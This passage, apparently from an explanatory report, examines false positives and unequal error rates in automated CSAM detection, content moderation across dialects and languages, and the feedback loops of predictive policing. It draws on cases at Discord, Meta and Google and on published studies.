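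Companies use classifiers on pictures that nobody has catalogued, and human reviewers then check what the classifiers flag. Hash matching still produces the vast majority of reports, according to *An Update on Voluntary Detection of CSAM*, an explainer from the Tech Coalition, an industry group. A classifier's false positives tend to be pictures that resemble abuse, such as a close-up of a child's genitals taken for a doctor. According to Google's *How we detect, remove and report child sexual abuse material*, the company's systems recognise harmless scenes such as a child in the bath. Medical photographs are harder to judge, because a reviewer who sees only the picture has little more information than the classifier did.

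Discord also uses a method between hashing and classification. It measures how similar an upload is to known abuse images, using an open-source model that analyses what a picture depicts. This can find new material, but it also widens the range of pictures that count as similar.

### Discord's bans over harmless images

In early July 2026, Discord users began to report bans for posting pictures of grids, such as chessboards, Minecraft inventories and, according to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1585* (2026), spreadsheets. A user called tallcowyt publicised the problem on X. Discord had permanently suspended their account for alleged child abuse material after they posted a Minecraft screenshot, according to Dellinger's *Discord Goes Ban-Happy, Suspends People for Benign Images* (2026).

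Discord explained the failure in a series of posts, which donn copied in full. Its software had matched harmless pictures to known harmful material. Discord expected occasional false matches, and its procedure was to pause the user's uploads while a staff member checked the picture. Because of a bug, the software banned the account instead. Staff then reviewed the pictures and cleared the accounts, but the same bug stopped the software from lifting the bans.

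Discord did not say which of its matching tools had failed. In the title of a thread, donn blamed a "neural hash collision", but that is a guess. One new entry on a list or a looser threshold could also have caused the sudden run of grids.

Discord mistakenly banned about 8,200 accounts between May and the end of the week before the announcement, and about 200 more over the following weekend. Its chief technology officer, Stanislav Vishnevskiy, linked only the weekend's 200 bans to "grid-like images" and attributed the earlier ones to "other benign images", according to GMX's *Discord apologises for bug which mistakenly banned over 8,000 accounts*. Press reports tended to attribute all of the bans to grids.

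Users seem to have exposed the bug because the mistakes had become easy to describe, rather than because they had become more frequent. Spread evenly over about 65 days at most, the 8,200 earlier bans come to at least 125 a day, compared with about 100 a day over the weekend. For two months, each banned user had seen only one ban, which they couldn't explain. Once the pictures were all grids, strangers could compare cases and see what they had in common.

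Discord's own staff had cleared thousands of accounts that remained banned, so a daily check for such accounts would have revealed the bug almost immediately. The company admitted that it should have caught the problem sooner and promised better safeguards. It also said it had unbanned everyone affected, but Windows Central's *We've unbanned everyone affected by this bug* notes that X users added a correction disputing this.

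As Windows Central notes, the total is very small for a service with more than 200 million monthly users. It amounts to about one user in 24,000. It would be more useful to compare the total with the number of accounts Discord rightly banned for abuse material over the same two months.

The bans probably did not lead to police investigations. Discord said in 2023 that it reports a user to NCMEC only after a person has confirmed the match, and staff had cleared these accounts. donn feared that under proposed EU rules on scanning private messages, a picture of a grid would have led to a police report. That would depend on whether a person had to check the match first.

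### One wrong entry in Meta's image bank

Correct reviews also failed to stop the error in the case of the Colombian police cartoon, which Meta's software removed because a reviewer had wrongly added it to a list called a Media Matching Service bank. Users won 210 of their 215 appeals (98%), but each successful appeal restored only one post. The cartoon stayed in the bank, so the software kept removing other copies.

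The post that led to the ruling had done almost no harm. The Oversight Board found that three people had viewed it and nobody had reported it. Meta can set a bank to scan existing posts as well as new uploads, which would explain how the software found a 16-month-old comment.

This user had appealed to Meta and lost, so the case was presumably one of the five unsuccessful appeals among the 215. If the appeal had succeeded like the other 210, the user would have had no reason to go to the Board, and the picture might have stayed in the bank for longer. After the Board took the case, Meta also cancelled the penalties it had placed on the users' accounts.

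The Board asked Meta to re-examine entries that produce many successful appeals, to set a time limit for removing wrong ones, and to publish error rates for its banks by policy. Meta accepted the first request in part. Some of its teams already had an "appeals circuit breaker", which suspends an entry after a small number of successful appeals if the success rate is high enough, and Meta expected more teams to adopt it. If one had suspended the entry in the Colombian case after ten successful appeals, the other 200 people might not have needed to appeal. For some established banks, staff already identified entries with high appeal rates within 48 hours. Meta planned to set time limits bank by bank.

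Meta refused to publish the error rates, arguing that figures for individual image banks could confuse readers because a later step may correct an earlier mistake. That is a fair objection to counting every wrong entry as a wrongful removal. But Meta could have published the number of wrongful removals that remained after the later steps, and in the Colombian case those steps had left the picture in the bank.

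Outsiders also can't tell how far a wrong entry might spread. The Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT, 2022), an American advocacy group, noted in its comment on the case that Meta disclosed little about its banks. CDT could not determine whether they included hashes from the database that technology companies share through the Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism. If companies copy one another's lists, one reviewer's mistake can remove a picture from several platforms, and a successful appeal on one may not correct the others.

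A circuit breaker works when many people appeal over the same picture. It would not have helped the parents in the next cases, because nobody else had the photographs they took.

### Medical photographs and Google

In February 2021 a father in San Francisco noticed that his toddler's penis was swollen and took photographs on his Android phone to track the problem. The phone copied them to Google's servers. A nurse then asked the family to send photographs so that a doctor could examine them before a video consultation. The doctor prescribed antibiotics, which cleared up the infection. The New York Times' *A Dad Took Photos of His Naked Toddler for the Doctor* (2022) identifies the father only as Mark.

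Two days after taking the photographs, Mark lost his Google account, including his emails, contacts and pictures of his son's first years. He also lost his phone number, because Google was his phone company. Without the number and email address, he could not receive the security codes he needed for other services. He appealed and explained the infection, but a few days later Google refused to restore the account and gave no reason.

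Meanwhile, San Francisco police had obtained warrants for everything in Mark's account, including his searches, location history and messages. The investigator concluded that no crime had occurred and tried to contact Mark, but his phone number and email address no longer worked. Mark learned of the investigation by post in December. He sent Google the police report with a second appeal, which also failed.

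A day after Mark's account closed, the same thing happened to Cassio, a father in Houston who had photographed his son's infection at a paediatrician's request. He was buying a house when he lost his account. A detective cleared him after seeing his messages to the paediatrician. Pixel Envy's *From 2022, on Google's Account Locking Practices* reports that neither father recovered his account, though one retrieved some data that Google had given to the police.

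Human review did not prevent these bans. Google's classifier flagged the photographs, and under the company's procedure a moderator would then have confirmed that they met the legal definition of abuse material. The newspaper's reporter, Kashmir Hill, saw Mark's photographs and understood why they were flagged, since they were explicit. They were innocent because of his reason for taking them, which the pictures did not show. Mark explained that reason in his appeal, and Google should have corrected the mistake then.

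Google stood by both decisions. Claire Lilley, its head of child safety operations, said the company had consulted paediatricians so that reviewers could recognise medical conditions, and that the reviewers had seen no rash or redness in Mark's pictures. The reviewers had also found a six-month-old video of a young child in bed with an unclothed woman. Mark did not remember it but thought it sounded like a morning with his wife and son. A company may enforce rules stricter than the law on its own service. But Google had also reported the fathers as suspects, and the police, who had access to all of Mark's account, were better placed to judge whether that suspicion was justified.

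Wrongful reports can also inflate the figures that people use to judge whether scanning works. In 2021, NCMEC said it had alerted the authorities to more than 4,260 potential new child victims, including both boys. NCMEC also adds newly found abuse images to the list it shares with companies. When Mark's wife learned this, she deleted the photographs from her iPhone in case Apple flagged her account too.

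Nobody knows how many parents have had the same experience. Google closed more than 270,000 accounts over child abuse material in 2021, and people who are wrongly accused have strong reasons to keep quiet. Later in 2022 the newspaper brought more cases to Google's attention. Tsai (2023), in *Google Changes Appeals Process for Suspected Child Abuse Images*, quotes the newspaper's report on a mother in Colorado whose nine-year-old had used her old phone to upload a video of himself dancing naked. She waited four months to get her account back. Google restored it after the newspaper asked about the case, but did not tell her it was working again.

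That December, Google began letting people add context to their appeals, as Hill (2022) reported in *Google changes its appeals process for accounts flagged as containing CSAM*. Google now allows two appeals in such cases, and a person considers any new information in the second. It may also issue a warning or restrict some services instead of closing the account. A lesser penalty would have left Mark with a working phone number, so the investigator could have reached him.

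### Meta's child exploitation bans in 2025

Mark knew which photographs had led to his ban, but in 2025 many people complained that Meta had accused them of child sexual exploitation without identifying any post. More than 500 users contacted the BBC about bans of various kinds, many of them for alleged child sexual exploitation. The BBC's *Angry, confused and worried about police* describes several of their cases.

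A former teacher from London, whom the BBC calls Ryan, lost his Instagram account in May. He spent a month appealing, and the BBC understands that a human moderator then confirmed the ban. Instagram restored the account and apologised at the end of July. Hours after the BBC asked Meta about the case, the company banned him again, from both Instagram and Facebook. He got his Facebook account back two days later but remained locked out of Instagram. A 21-year-old in Texas who hoped to work in juvenile justice was banned for just over two weeks, and Meta restored her account about seven hours after the BBC raised her case. 7 on Your Side Investigates, an American local television programme, reported a similar ban on a paediatric intensive care nurse.

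Meta acknowledged in June that it had wrongly banned some Facebook groups but denied any wider problem. It did not comment on the individual cases but often reversed bans after journalists asked about them. Those reversals show that the bans were hard to defend and that ordinary appeals had failed to correct them. They are weak evidence of how common the mistakes were, because journalists raise the most persuasive cases.

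It is also unclear what kind of detector was at fault. The woman in Texas wondered whether software had mistaken her and a friend of the same age for children in a picture of them in bikini tops. If so, a classifier made the mistake. But a ban could also have started with something other than a picture the user had posted. *Instagram and Facebook can now disable accounts* (Schneider, 2025) noted that Meta changed its rules in July so that it could disable a user's whole account for liking or saving child abuse content. Earlier rules had mentioned only restrictions on some features.

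That month Meta said it had removed 635,000 accounts over sexualised comments and imagery concerning children. Comparing that figure with the 500 complaints to the BBC would not give an error rate, because many of the complaints concerned other rules and most people who lose an account never write to a broadcaster.

In June 2026, the Oversight Board (2026) asked Meta to publish detailed data on account closures, let users give written reasons when they appeal, and have human reviewers take borderline cases first. The case concerned abuse and threats from an Instagram account with more than 70,000 followers, but being able to give written reasons would matter at least as much to someone accused over a family photograph.

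### How many reports police can use

Scanning also finds real abuse, on a scale that no other method is likely to match. NCMEC received 29.3 million reports in 2021. Most were about pictures already in circulation, so its 40 analysts focused on images they had not seen before, which may show a child who is still in danger. The reports led to 4,260 potential new victims, about one for every 6,900 reports. Even if some were wrongly identified, as the two boys were, the total probably included many children whom nobody would otherwise have found.

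The number of these reports that reached Germany's Federal Criminal Police Office (BKA) rose from 55,635 in 2020 to more than 205,000 in 2024, according to a BKA graphic. About half were relevant under German criminal law in both 2023 (89,336 reports) and 2024 (about 106,000). The other 99,000 or so in 2024, about 270 a day, described no offence under German law.

A relevant report does not always lead to a suspect. According to heise online's *Sexual abuse*, BKA president Holger Münch said the agency had passed cases from the 2024 reports to state authorities 16,000 times. One case can combine several reports, so police did not necessarily drop the other 90,000 relevant ones. Münch said that 75% of leads currently identify a suspect. He expected this to rise to 95% if internet providers had to keep customers' IP addresses for three months, so at least some leads fail for reasons unrelated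 to the detectors.

A Bundestag document nonetheless states that a considerable part of the detection of these crimes already depends on the reports. The BKA continued to receive more than 10,000 reports a month after the EU law that permitted voluntary scanning of private messages expired in 2026, according to *Weiterhin massenhaft Hinweise auf Kindesmissbrauch* ("Still masses of reports of child abuse") (Meister, 2026).

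None of these figures gives the share of reported people who were innocent. Some reports were irrelevant only because laws differ between countries, and the published totals combine hash matches with classifier results, which fail in different ways. *Chat control evaluation report*, a critique by Breyer, an opponent of message scanning, quotes the European Commission as conceding in its 2025 evaluation that "available data are insufficient" to judge whether the scanning is proportionate. To make that judgment possible, police would have to record why they set each report aside and send the reason to the company that made the report. In Mark's case, police had reached a conclusion, but he had to give it to Google himself, and it changed nothing.

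## Moderation errors that fall unevenly on languages and groups

The error rates that platforms publish, such as Meta's figure of 13% fewer mistakes for its language models, are averages over everyone who posts. A detector can do well on average but badly for a small group, because a small group has little effect on the average. Suppose a platform's software checks a million harmless posts, of which 50,000 are in a minority dialect. It wrongly removes 10% of the dialect posts (5,000) and 1% of the rest (9,500), so the overall false positive rate is 1.45%. The dialect accounts for 5% of the posts but more than a third of the wrongful removals. If the platform halved the error rate for everyone else, the average would fall below 1%, but the rate for the dialect's speakers would still be 10%.

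Moderation errors can fall unevenly on languages and groups because annotators misjudged one group's speech when they labelled the training data, because a word means different things when different speakers use it, or because the training data contains little of a language.

### African American English

Much of the early evidence on labels concerns African American English (AAE), a dialect used by many Black Americans and some other people. *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (Sap, Card and colleagues, 2019) examined two collections of tweets, of about 25,000 and 100,000, that crowd workers had labelled and researchers often used to train detectors. Sap's team used a statistical model to estimate from each tweet's vocabulary how likely it was to be in AAE. That estimate correlated with the label "offensive" in the first collection (r = 0.42) and with "abusive" in the second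 (r = 0.35).

The team then trained a classifier on each collection. Among tweets that the crowd workers had not labelled offensive, the first classifier flagged 46.3% of those in AAE as offensive, against 9.0% of those in white-aligned English. Yet its accuracy was higher on AAE tweets (94.3%) than on white-aligned ones (87.5%), probably because the crowd workers had labelled most of the AAE tweets offensive. If 95 of 100 tweets are labelled offensive, a classifier that flags all 100 is 95% accurate even though it wrongly flags all five of the others. A platform that compared only accuracy across groups would have concluded that the classifier worked better for AAE speakers.

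The pattern held in a collection of 56 million other tweets, where both classifiers were more than twice as likely to call an AAE tweet offensive or abusive as a white-aligned one. Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber (2019), in *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets*, found a bias in the same direction with classifiers trained on five sets of Twitter data. Perspective, a commercial toxicity detector from Google's sister company Jigsaw, behaved similarly. It gave "I saw him yesterday" a toxicity score of 6% and "I saw his ass yesterday", which means the same in AAE, 95%.

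Sap and colleagues tested whether annotators would label tweets differently if they knew more about them. They had separate groups of workers rate 1,351 tweets. One group saw only the tweet, another also saw its likely dialect, and the third was asked to consider the author's likely race. With no extra information, workers said 42.5% of the time that a tweet in African American English could offend someone. That fell to 33.1% when they knew the dialect and 30.1% when they thought about race. Three quarters of the workers were white, and some may have softened their ratings to avoid seeming prejudiced. The experiment also measured only the labels, so it doesn't show how much better a classifier trained on the new ones would be.

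A follow-up, *Annotators with Attitudes* (2021), linked high ratings of AAE posts to annotators' scores on a scale of racist beliefs. To the researchers' surprise, the annotators' own race made no difference, so recruiting a more diverse group may not be enough. Better labels may not be enough either. *Demoting Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (2020) argues that a model can learn to associate AAE with abuse even from perfect annotations. This could easily happen with the smaller of Sap's collections, which probably contained little harmless AAE from the start because its creators had gathered tweets by searching for terms from a hate speech database.

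### Words that name a group

Some words are insults from one speaker and friendly from another. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (Sabadin, Harding and Kingston, 2026) describes how four detectors performed on HateCheck, a public set of test sentences from 2021. They handled harmless swearing almost perfectly, but were right only about 18% to 40% of the time when people used a reclaimed slur about themselves or their friends. Friendly uses of slurs are rare in training data, while harmless swearing is common. A human reviewer may also lack the necessary context, as with the medical photographs.

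Neutral words for a group cause trouble too. Proebsting, Anigboro and colleagues (2024), in *Identity-related Speech Suppression in Generative AI Content Moderation*, audited five systems that companies can use to filter text: Perspective, Google's moderation service, OpenAI's, Llama Guard, and Anthropic's Claude with a moderation prompt. Unlike Sap's team, they mostly studied text *about* groups rather than text *by* their members. For each of nine groups they calculated:

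speech suppression = false positive rate for harmless text about the group / false positive rate for all harmless text

A value of 2 means the system flags harmless text about the group twice as often as harmless text in general. Google's service and Perspective return scores instead of flags, so the team compared median scores for those two.

The audit used seven datasets containing about 568,000 texts. Four contained short posts and comments, and three contained longer material of the kind people might write with AI: a test set from OpenAI, film plots, and summaries of television episodes. Labelling thousands of plots by hand would have been expensive, so the team relied on age ratings. If a film was rated PG-13 or milder, they counted any flag on its plot summary as an error. The table shows the group each system treated worst.

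| System | Short posts and comments | Longer texts |
|---|---|---|
| Perspective | LGBT, 1.58 | men, 1.22 |
| Google | non-Christian religions, 1.20 | non-Christian religions, 3.58 |
| OpenAI (flags) | non-Christian religions, 2.19 | men, 5.05 |
| Llama Guard | white people, 2.33 | non-Christian religions, 2.35 |
| Claude | white people, 1.97 | men, 2.96 |

All five systems treated text about non-Christian religions badly. Otherwise, the worst-treated group was often not a minority. The ratio of a group's false-flag rate to the system's overall rate can also mislead readers about how much text a system blocks. OpenAI's service wrongly flagged about 3% of the longer texts overall, and its ratio for men was 5.05, so it flagged roughly 15% of the harmless longer texts about men. Claude had a lower ratio for men but flagged about 25% of those texts, because its overall rate was 8%.

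The systems tended to flag text about disability as self-harm, text about non-Christian religions as hate, and text about sexual orientation, gay or straight, as sexual content. Most wrongly flagged plot summaries described violence, and films about men may contain more of it, which could explain why the systems flagged text about men. Proebsting and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot attribute such results to the identity alone.

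One of the audit's datasets avoids this by putting different identity words into the same short phrases. OpenAI had trained its detector on phrases like these, and the detector's suppression score was zero or close to it for seven of the nine groups. The score was still 3.59 for LGBT terms and 1.83 for terms meaning "straight". Targeted training can therefore remove the effect of a word, though it didn't here for words about sexual orientation. The audit measured only wrongful flags, so a system could score well by missing a great deal of real hate.

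### Languages with little training data

Sabadin and colleagues measured both kinds of error in eleven languages by running five freely available systems on sentences that native speakers had written or checked. Some sentences were harmless but resembled hate speech, for example because they quoted it to object to it. Others were hateful but contained no slur or swear word. The table shows averages, calculated from the published results, for two of the systems, both language models built for moderation.

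| Language | Qwen3Guard 8B: harmless flagged | Qwen3Guard 8B: hate missed | PolyGuard: harmless flagged | PolyGuard: hate missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 26.2% | 8.6% | 60.7% | 0.7% |
| Arabic | 28.7% | 63.4% | 69.0% | 15.9% |
| Hindi in Latin script | 19.9% | 77.1% | 56.7% | 40.0% |
| Average of all eleven | 27.0% | 23.9% | 62.3% | 7.9% |

Qwen3Guard missed about a quarter of the hateful sentences on average, but its rates for English and Hindi both differed substantially from that average. Both models wrongly flagged harmless sentences least often in Hindi, but they also had trouble recognising hate in Hindi at all, so the low rate of wrongful flags does not show that they treated Hindi speakers best. PolyGuard flagged more harmless sentences in Arabic than in any other language, and missed more hate in Arabic than in any language except Hindi.

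A larger model did not close the gap between languages. Qwen3Guard 8B was far better than a much smaller version at telling hateful sentences from harmless ones in nine languages, but barely better in Arabic and no better in Hindi. Native speakers could tell the Arabic sentences apart well, so the sentences themselves don't explain the weak result in Arabic.

Some gaps between languages are noise. If a system had a true error rate of 10% in each of ten languages, testing 100 sentences per language would still produce an average gap of 9.2 points between the best and worst results. Qwen3Guard's wrongful flags varied between languages no more than chance would produce, but the gap in missed hate was 68.6 points, compared with the 23.5 expected from chance. The three researchers have ties to a company that sells a rival approach to detection, and they tested models designed to screen requests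 to chatbots, not social media posts. Both are reasons for caution about the absolute error rates, but neither obviously explains why Arabic and Hindi did so much worse than the rest.

Facebook was slow to respond when Myanmar's military used the platform to incite violence against the Rohingya minority in 2017. According to Human Rights Watch's *Video Unavailable* (2020), an expert on the country blamed the slow response on a shortage of moderators who spoke Burmese and on software that could not read a common Burmese font.

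### Arabic and Hebrew on Meta's platforms

York and McSherry (2026), in *Automated Moderation Is Here to Stay*, cite a statistic from the internal Meta documents that the whistleblower Frances Haugen leaked. According to press reports in 2021, Meta's software for detecting terrorist content wrongly deleted non-violent Arabic content 77% of the time. This probably means that 77% of the deletions were wrong, a precision of 23%, because deleting 77% of all harmless Arabic posts would have removed most Arabic content from Facebook. The figure is evidence of a bad detector, but without the same figure for other languages, it is not evidence of unequal treatment.

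In 2022, BSR, a consultancy that Meta had asked to review its conduct during the May 2021 fighting in Israel and Gaza, found that Meta had over-enforced its rules in Arabic. It also found that Meta had a classifier for hostile speech in Arabic but none in Hebrew. Even if people broke the rules equally often in both languages, the software would scan only the Arabic posts, so Arabic speakers would suffer nearly all of its false positives. People threatened in Hebrew posts would have to rely on someone reporting those posts.

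Some imbalances on Facebook have causes other than software. Common Dreams (2021) reported that Human Rights Watch also objected to Facebook removing content at governments' request, and noted that a unit of Israel's State Attorney's Office flags posts to social media companies.

### Deleted evidence of war crimes

Filters for extremist content have a similar problem with context, because a video that a platform has good reason to remove as propaganda can also be evidence that investigators have good reason to keep. In 2017 the International Criminal Court issued an arrest warrant for Mahmoud al-Werfalli, a Libyan commander, largely on the basis of seven videos of killings, some of which his own unit had posted.

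In August 2017, YouTube announced that it was using machine learning to find extremist videos. Syrians had by then been filming attacks on their towns and uploading the footage for years. By that November, The Intercept's *YouTube and Facebook Are Removing Evidence of Atrocities* (2017) reported human rights groups' complaints that the platforms routinely removed evidence of war crimes. *The moderation of extremist content is prone to error, causing real-world harm* (York, 2022) explains that a classifier trained on Islamic State videos learns what they look like but not why somebody posted them.

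The Syrian Archive, a project that saves copies of such footage, counted at least 206,077 videos documenting rights violations that had become unavailable on YouTube by May 2019. By June 2020, 361,061 of the 1.75 million YouTube videos it had saved, or 21%, were no longer online. Human Rights Watch checked the posts it had cited in its reports and found 11% missing.

These figures overstate what the platforms removed, because users also delete their own posts or make them private, and error messages seldom give the reason. The removals can't all be attributed to software either, because YouTube says its reviewers still checked suspected extremist videos until March 2020. Successful requests for reinstatement are firmer evidence. Mnemonic, the organisation that runs the archive, helped restore 650,357 pieces of content across platforms, all of which the companies had taken down themselves.

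When nobody has saved a copy, recovery is hard partly because investigators have to know that a post existed before they can ask for it. In early 2020, YouTube's systems flagged 93.4% of the videos it removed, and about half of those came down before anyone had watched them. A European investigator told Human Rights Watch that a deleted post usually leaves traces in other people's comments, unless it was removed before anyone saw it.

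Another obstacle is the American Stored Communications Act, which generally bars companies from handing over users' content without a warrant. Neither the International Criminal Court nor United Nations investigators can issue one, so they have to ask a national police force to make the request. When Gambia went to court in 2020 to get posts by Myanmar officials from Facebook for a genocide case, the company objected under this law, though it later gave some data to a UN investigation. Deleted content may also be gone by the time a case begins, because international cases often start years after the crime and companies keep such content for limited and mostly undisclosed periods.

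Human Rights Watch accepts that platforms should remove content that incites violence. It wants an independent archive to hold this content for investigators, much as the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC) keeps images of child abuse. The archive would preserve evidence even if the filters became no more accurate, but somebody would have to decide who may see it.

### Unequal removals and unequal rule-breaking

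A platform can answer many of these complaints by arguing that it removes more of one group's posts because that group breaks the rules more often. Removal counts alone are not enough to refute this. In the hypothetical example below, each group writes 100,000 posts, and the software catches 80% of violations. It wrongly removes 0.5% of harmless posts, except in the last column, where it wrongly removes 2.1%.

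| | Group A | Group B, if it breaks more rules | Group B, if the software makes more mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violating posts | 1,000 | 3,000 | 1,000 |
| Rightly removed | 800 | 2,400 | 800 |
| Wrongly removed | 495 | 485 | 2,079 |
| Total removed | 1,295 | 2,885 | 2,879 |

Group B loses more than twice as many posts as group A in either case, and its members would see almost the same total.

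In the dispute over whether American platforms censor conservatives, there is good evidence that differences in users' behavior can help explain differences in enforcement. *What Does Research Tell Us About Technology Platform "Censorship"?* (Macpherson, 2025) reviews the research for the advocacy group Public Knowledge. A study in *Nature* found that a platform suspended conservative users more often than liberal ones, but that conservative users also shared far more links to low-quality news sites. This held even when only Republicans judged the quality of the sites, so the judges' politics are unlikely to explain it. A 2020 study of YouTube found that comments under right-leaning videos were more likely to disappear. Among videos with similar levels of misinformation, extreme content and audience dislikes, the difference was no longer significant.

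Macpherson concludes that platforms do not single out conservatives but do over-moderate minorities. Both claims may be true, but the second has to pass the same tests as the first. Sap's comparison across 56 million tweets does not pass them because it assumes, as the team states in a footnote, that the average tweet is equally toxic across dialects. The comparison of 46.3% with 9.0% is stronger because it excludes tweets that annotators considered offensive.

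*Lost in Moderation* (Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues, 2025) points out that a gap in false positive rates proves bias only if the labels are right and the groups' posts are equally hard to judge. A group with more borderline posts will get more false positives even from an unbiased detector. In Sap's data, label errors probably make the gap look too small. The calculation leaves out harmless AAE tweets that annotators wrongly labeled offensive, which are the ones a classifier trained on such labels is most likely to flag.

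Hartmann's team tested five commercial moderation services with 34 pairs of words for groups of people, swapping one word for the other in tens of thousands of sentences and leaving the rest unchanged. On every service, sentences scored as more hateful with a word for LGBTQIA+ people than with a majority term. Words for Latino and Asian people made little difference, and those for Latino people often lowered the score. Since the sentences were otherwise identical, differences in rule-breaking cannot explain these results.

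The swap test detects only the effect of the words the researchers swap. Google's service had wrongly flagged many sentences about Muslims, yet the swap test found no large effect for the word "Muslim", so other words in those sentences may have been responsible. Swapping can also change a sentence's meaning, as it would in a slogan such as "Black is beautiful".

Matching similar posts, as the YouTube study did, uses real content but doesn't test the platform's rules. If a rule bans a word that one group uses harmlessly, matching posts on that word will hide the bias. To test the rules as well, people who know the dialect or language have to reread a random sample of posts without being told what the software decided. Sabadin and colleagues calculate that if the normal error rate is 10%, it takes about 200 posts per language to reliably detect a rate of 20% in one language, and about 800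 to detect a rate of 15%. Researchers would need that many harmless posts to measure wrongful removals and the same number of violating posts to measure misses.

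## Predictive policing and the feedback loop in arrest data

Platforms can review a random sample of posts, but police have no such sample of crimes. A crime that no officer sees and nobody reports leaves no police record. Software that directs patrols therefore affects which crimes are recorded, and when the next forecast uses those records, it partly reflects where officers went before.

Predictive policing uses statistics to pick out places or people for police attention before a crime occurs. According to R Street Institute's *What Works in American Policing Part 6*, the term spread in the United States in the late 2000s, when Los Angeles police chief William Bratton worked with federal officials on forecasting crime. Some systems forecast who will be involved in crime, but most research on feedback loops concerns systems that forecast where it will happen.

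### How software picks places to patrol

The best-documented place-based system is PredPol, which changed its name to Geolitica in 2021. As Jabri (2023), in *Algorithmic Policing*, describes it, the software divides a city into squares 500 feet (about 150 metres) on a side and calculates a crime rate λ for each one on every shift:

λ(t) = μ + Σ θω e^(−ω(t − tᵢ))

Here μ is the square's long-run background rate and the tᵢ are the times of past incidents there. Each incident immediately raises the rate by θω, and this increase fades at a speed set by ω. The squares with the highest rates become "boxes", which officers patrol when they are not answering calls. The software uses only the type, place and time of past incidents, and no information about individuals.

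The formula comes from seismology, where one earthquake makes aftershocks nearby more likely. *A Primer on Ethics in Mathematics* (2026) quotes a journalist's explanation that it suits earthquakes better than crime because "you have seismographs everywhere". Patrols are not everywhere, but a burglary usually enters the record anyway because the victim reports it, while drug possession seldom has a victim who would call. Researchers call the first kind of record a reported incident and the second a discovered incident, and only the second depends directly on where officers went.

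### Drug arrests in Oakland

In *To predict and serve?* (2016), Kristian Lum and William Isaac tested what PredPol's published algorithm would do with discovered incidents. They chose drug crime in Oakland, California, because they could estimate it without police data. They estimated how many drug users lived in each part of the city by combining a national health survey on drug use with a synthetic population, a computer-generated list of residents that matches the city's demographics.

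Estimated drug use in Oakland roughly followed the distribution of the population, but drug arrests in 2010 were concentrated around West Oakland and International Boulevard. These two areas, whose residents were largely non-white and low-income, had about 200 times as many drug arrests as areas elsewhere. When Lum and Isaac ran a predictive policing algorithm on the police records for every day of 2011, it mostly selected places where arrests were already disproportionately high for the estimated drug use. If police had followed its predictions, Black residents would have experienced targeted policing at about twice the rate of white residents, despite similar estimated drug use.

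That result involves no feedback, since the algorithm copied an imbalance in the records. To study feedback, Lum and Isaac ran a second simulation, in which officers found 20% more crime wherever the algorithm sent them and those extra crimes went into the next day's data. The algorithm's forecasts for the targeted squares then rose further and further above its forecasts for the rest. The 20% was an assumption that nobody had measured, chosen to show what would happen if officers looked harder in the targeted squares.

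A map of where drug users live may not show where drug crime happens, because people may buy or use drugs far from home. The Human Rights Data Analysis Group's *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias* argues that the home is still a reasonable guide, because about 65% of the Oakland incidents involved possession, not selling. People can also be caught with drugs on the way to work, but explaining a 200-fold gap this way would require an enormous amount of travel. The feedback result doesn't depend on the map, because the simulated extra crimes would distort even perfectly representative records.

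All of this was a computer simulation. Motherboard's *Minority Retort* reported that Oakland's police turned the software down, so there is no evidence from the city of how the loop would have affected its patrols.

### The urn model

*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) reduces the feedback loop to a model simple enough to solve. In the model, a police force has one officer and two districts, A and B. An urn of balls represents its records, with red balls for incidents in A and black balls for incidents in B.

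1. Each day the officer draws a ball at random, puts it back, and patrols the district of that colour.
2. The officer finds a crime there with a probability equal to the district's true crime rate.
3. If the officer finds one, a new ball of the same colour goes into the urn. If not, the urn stays as it was.
4. The next day's draw uses the new contents.

The aim is for each district's share of patrols to match its share of crime. The model's assumptions favor the police, since its officers discover crime at the true rate in both districts and show no prejudice.

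Suppose the two districts have equal crime rates and the urn starts with one ball of each colour. If the officer's first find is in A, the urn holds two red balls and one black, and A's chance of the next patrol rises from 1/2 to 2/3. If the next find is also in A, it rises to 3/4. Nothing in the process pulls it back towards 1/2, because the officer collects less and less evidence about B. The long-run share of red balls follows a beta distribution whose two parameters are the starting numbers of red and black balls. With one of each, every share from 0 to 100% is equally likely. With 60 red and 40 black, the share averages 60% and ends up between about 50% and 70% in most runs. Two districts with the same crime rate thus get permanently different policing because of the old records and luck.

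If crime rates differ at all between two districts, the district with the higher rate eventually gets every patrol. Ensign and colleagues give the example of rates of 10% and 11%, for which the correct split of patrols would be 47.6% to 52.4%.

This can take a very long time, however. Without random variation, an urn that starts evenly balanced with those rates reaches a nine-to-one split only after the number of balls for the quieter district has grown by a factor of about 3.5 billion. The process is much faster if old records expire, as they do in practice. PredPol's forecasts use a limited window of past data, which Ensign's team set at 180 days in its simulations of the software.

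### Two districts, month by month

In a hypothetical extreme case, records expire after one month, and a department divides its 1,000 monthly patrols in proportion to the incidents that patrols found the month before.

Suppose a patrol has a 10% chance of finding an incident in either of two districts, A and B. Because of an old imbalance, the department starts by sending 400 patrols to A and 600 to B, and they find 40 and 60 incidents. If the department assigns the next month's patrols in proportion to these counts, the split will again be 400 to 600, and it will stay that way every month. Anyone reading the records would conclude that B has 50% more crime than A, and each month's data would seem to confirm it.

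Now let the rates be 10% in A and 11% in B, and let the department start with an even split.

| Month | Patrols to A | Patrols to B | Incidents found in A | Incidents found in B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 500 | 500 | 50 | 55 |
| 2 | 476 | 524 | 48 | 58 |
| 3 | 452 | 548 | 45 | 60 |
| 10 | 298 | 702 | 30 | 77 |
| 24 | 100 | 900 | 10 | 99 |
| 50 | 9 | 991 | 1 | 109 |

In the second month the split of patrols is exactly right. After that, the ratio of B's patrols to A's grows by 10% every month, because B's incidents reflect both its higher crime rate and its larger number of patrols, and the department attributes the whole difference to crime. The total number of incidents found rises slowly from 105 to 110, so a department that judged the system by that figure would think it was improving.

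Ensign's team also ran the urn model with Oakland's numbers, giving each ball a 1% chance of disappearing each day. They compared the area with the most recorded incidents, 609, with a randomly chosen area that had 7. The estimated daily drug incidents were much closer, at 3.69 and 2.36, so the correct share of patrols for the first area was 61%. Over 1,000 simulated days, its share moved towards 100%.

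### Discounting what patrols find

Ensign and colleagues propose correcting the feedback loop by adding discovered incidents to the data only some of the time, and less often where a patrol was more likely to be. With two districts, the chance of keeping an incident equals the share of patrols sent to the other district.

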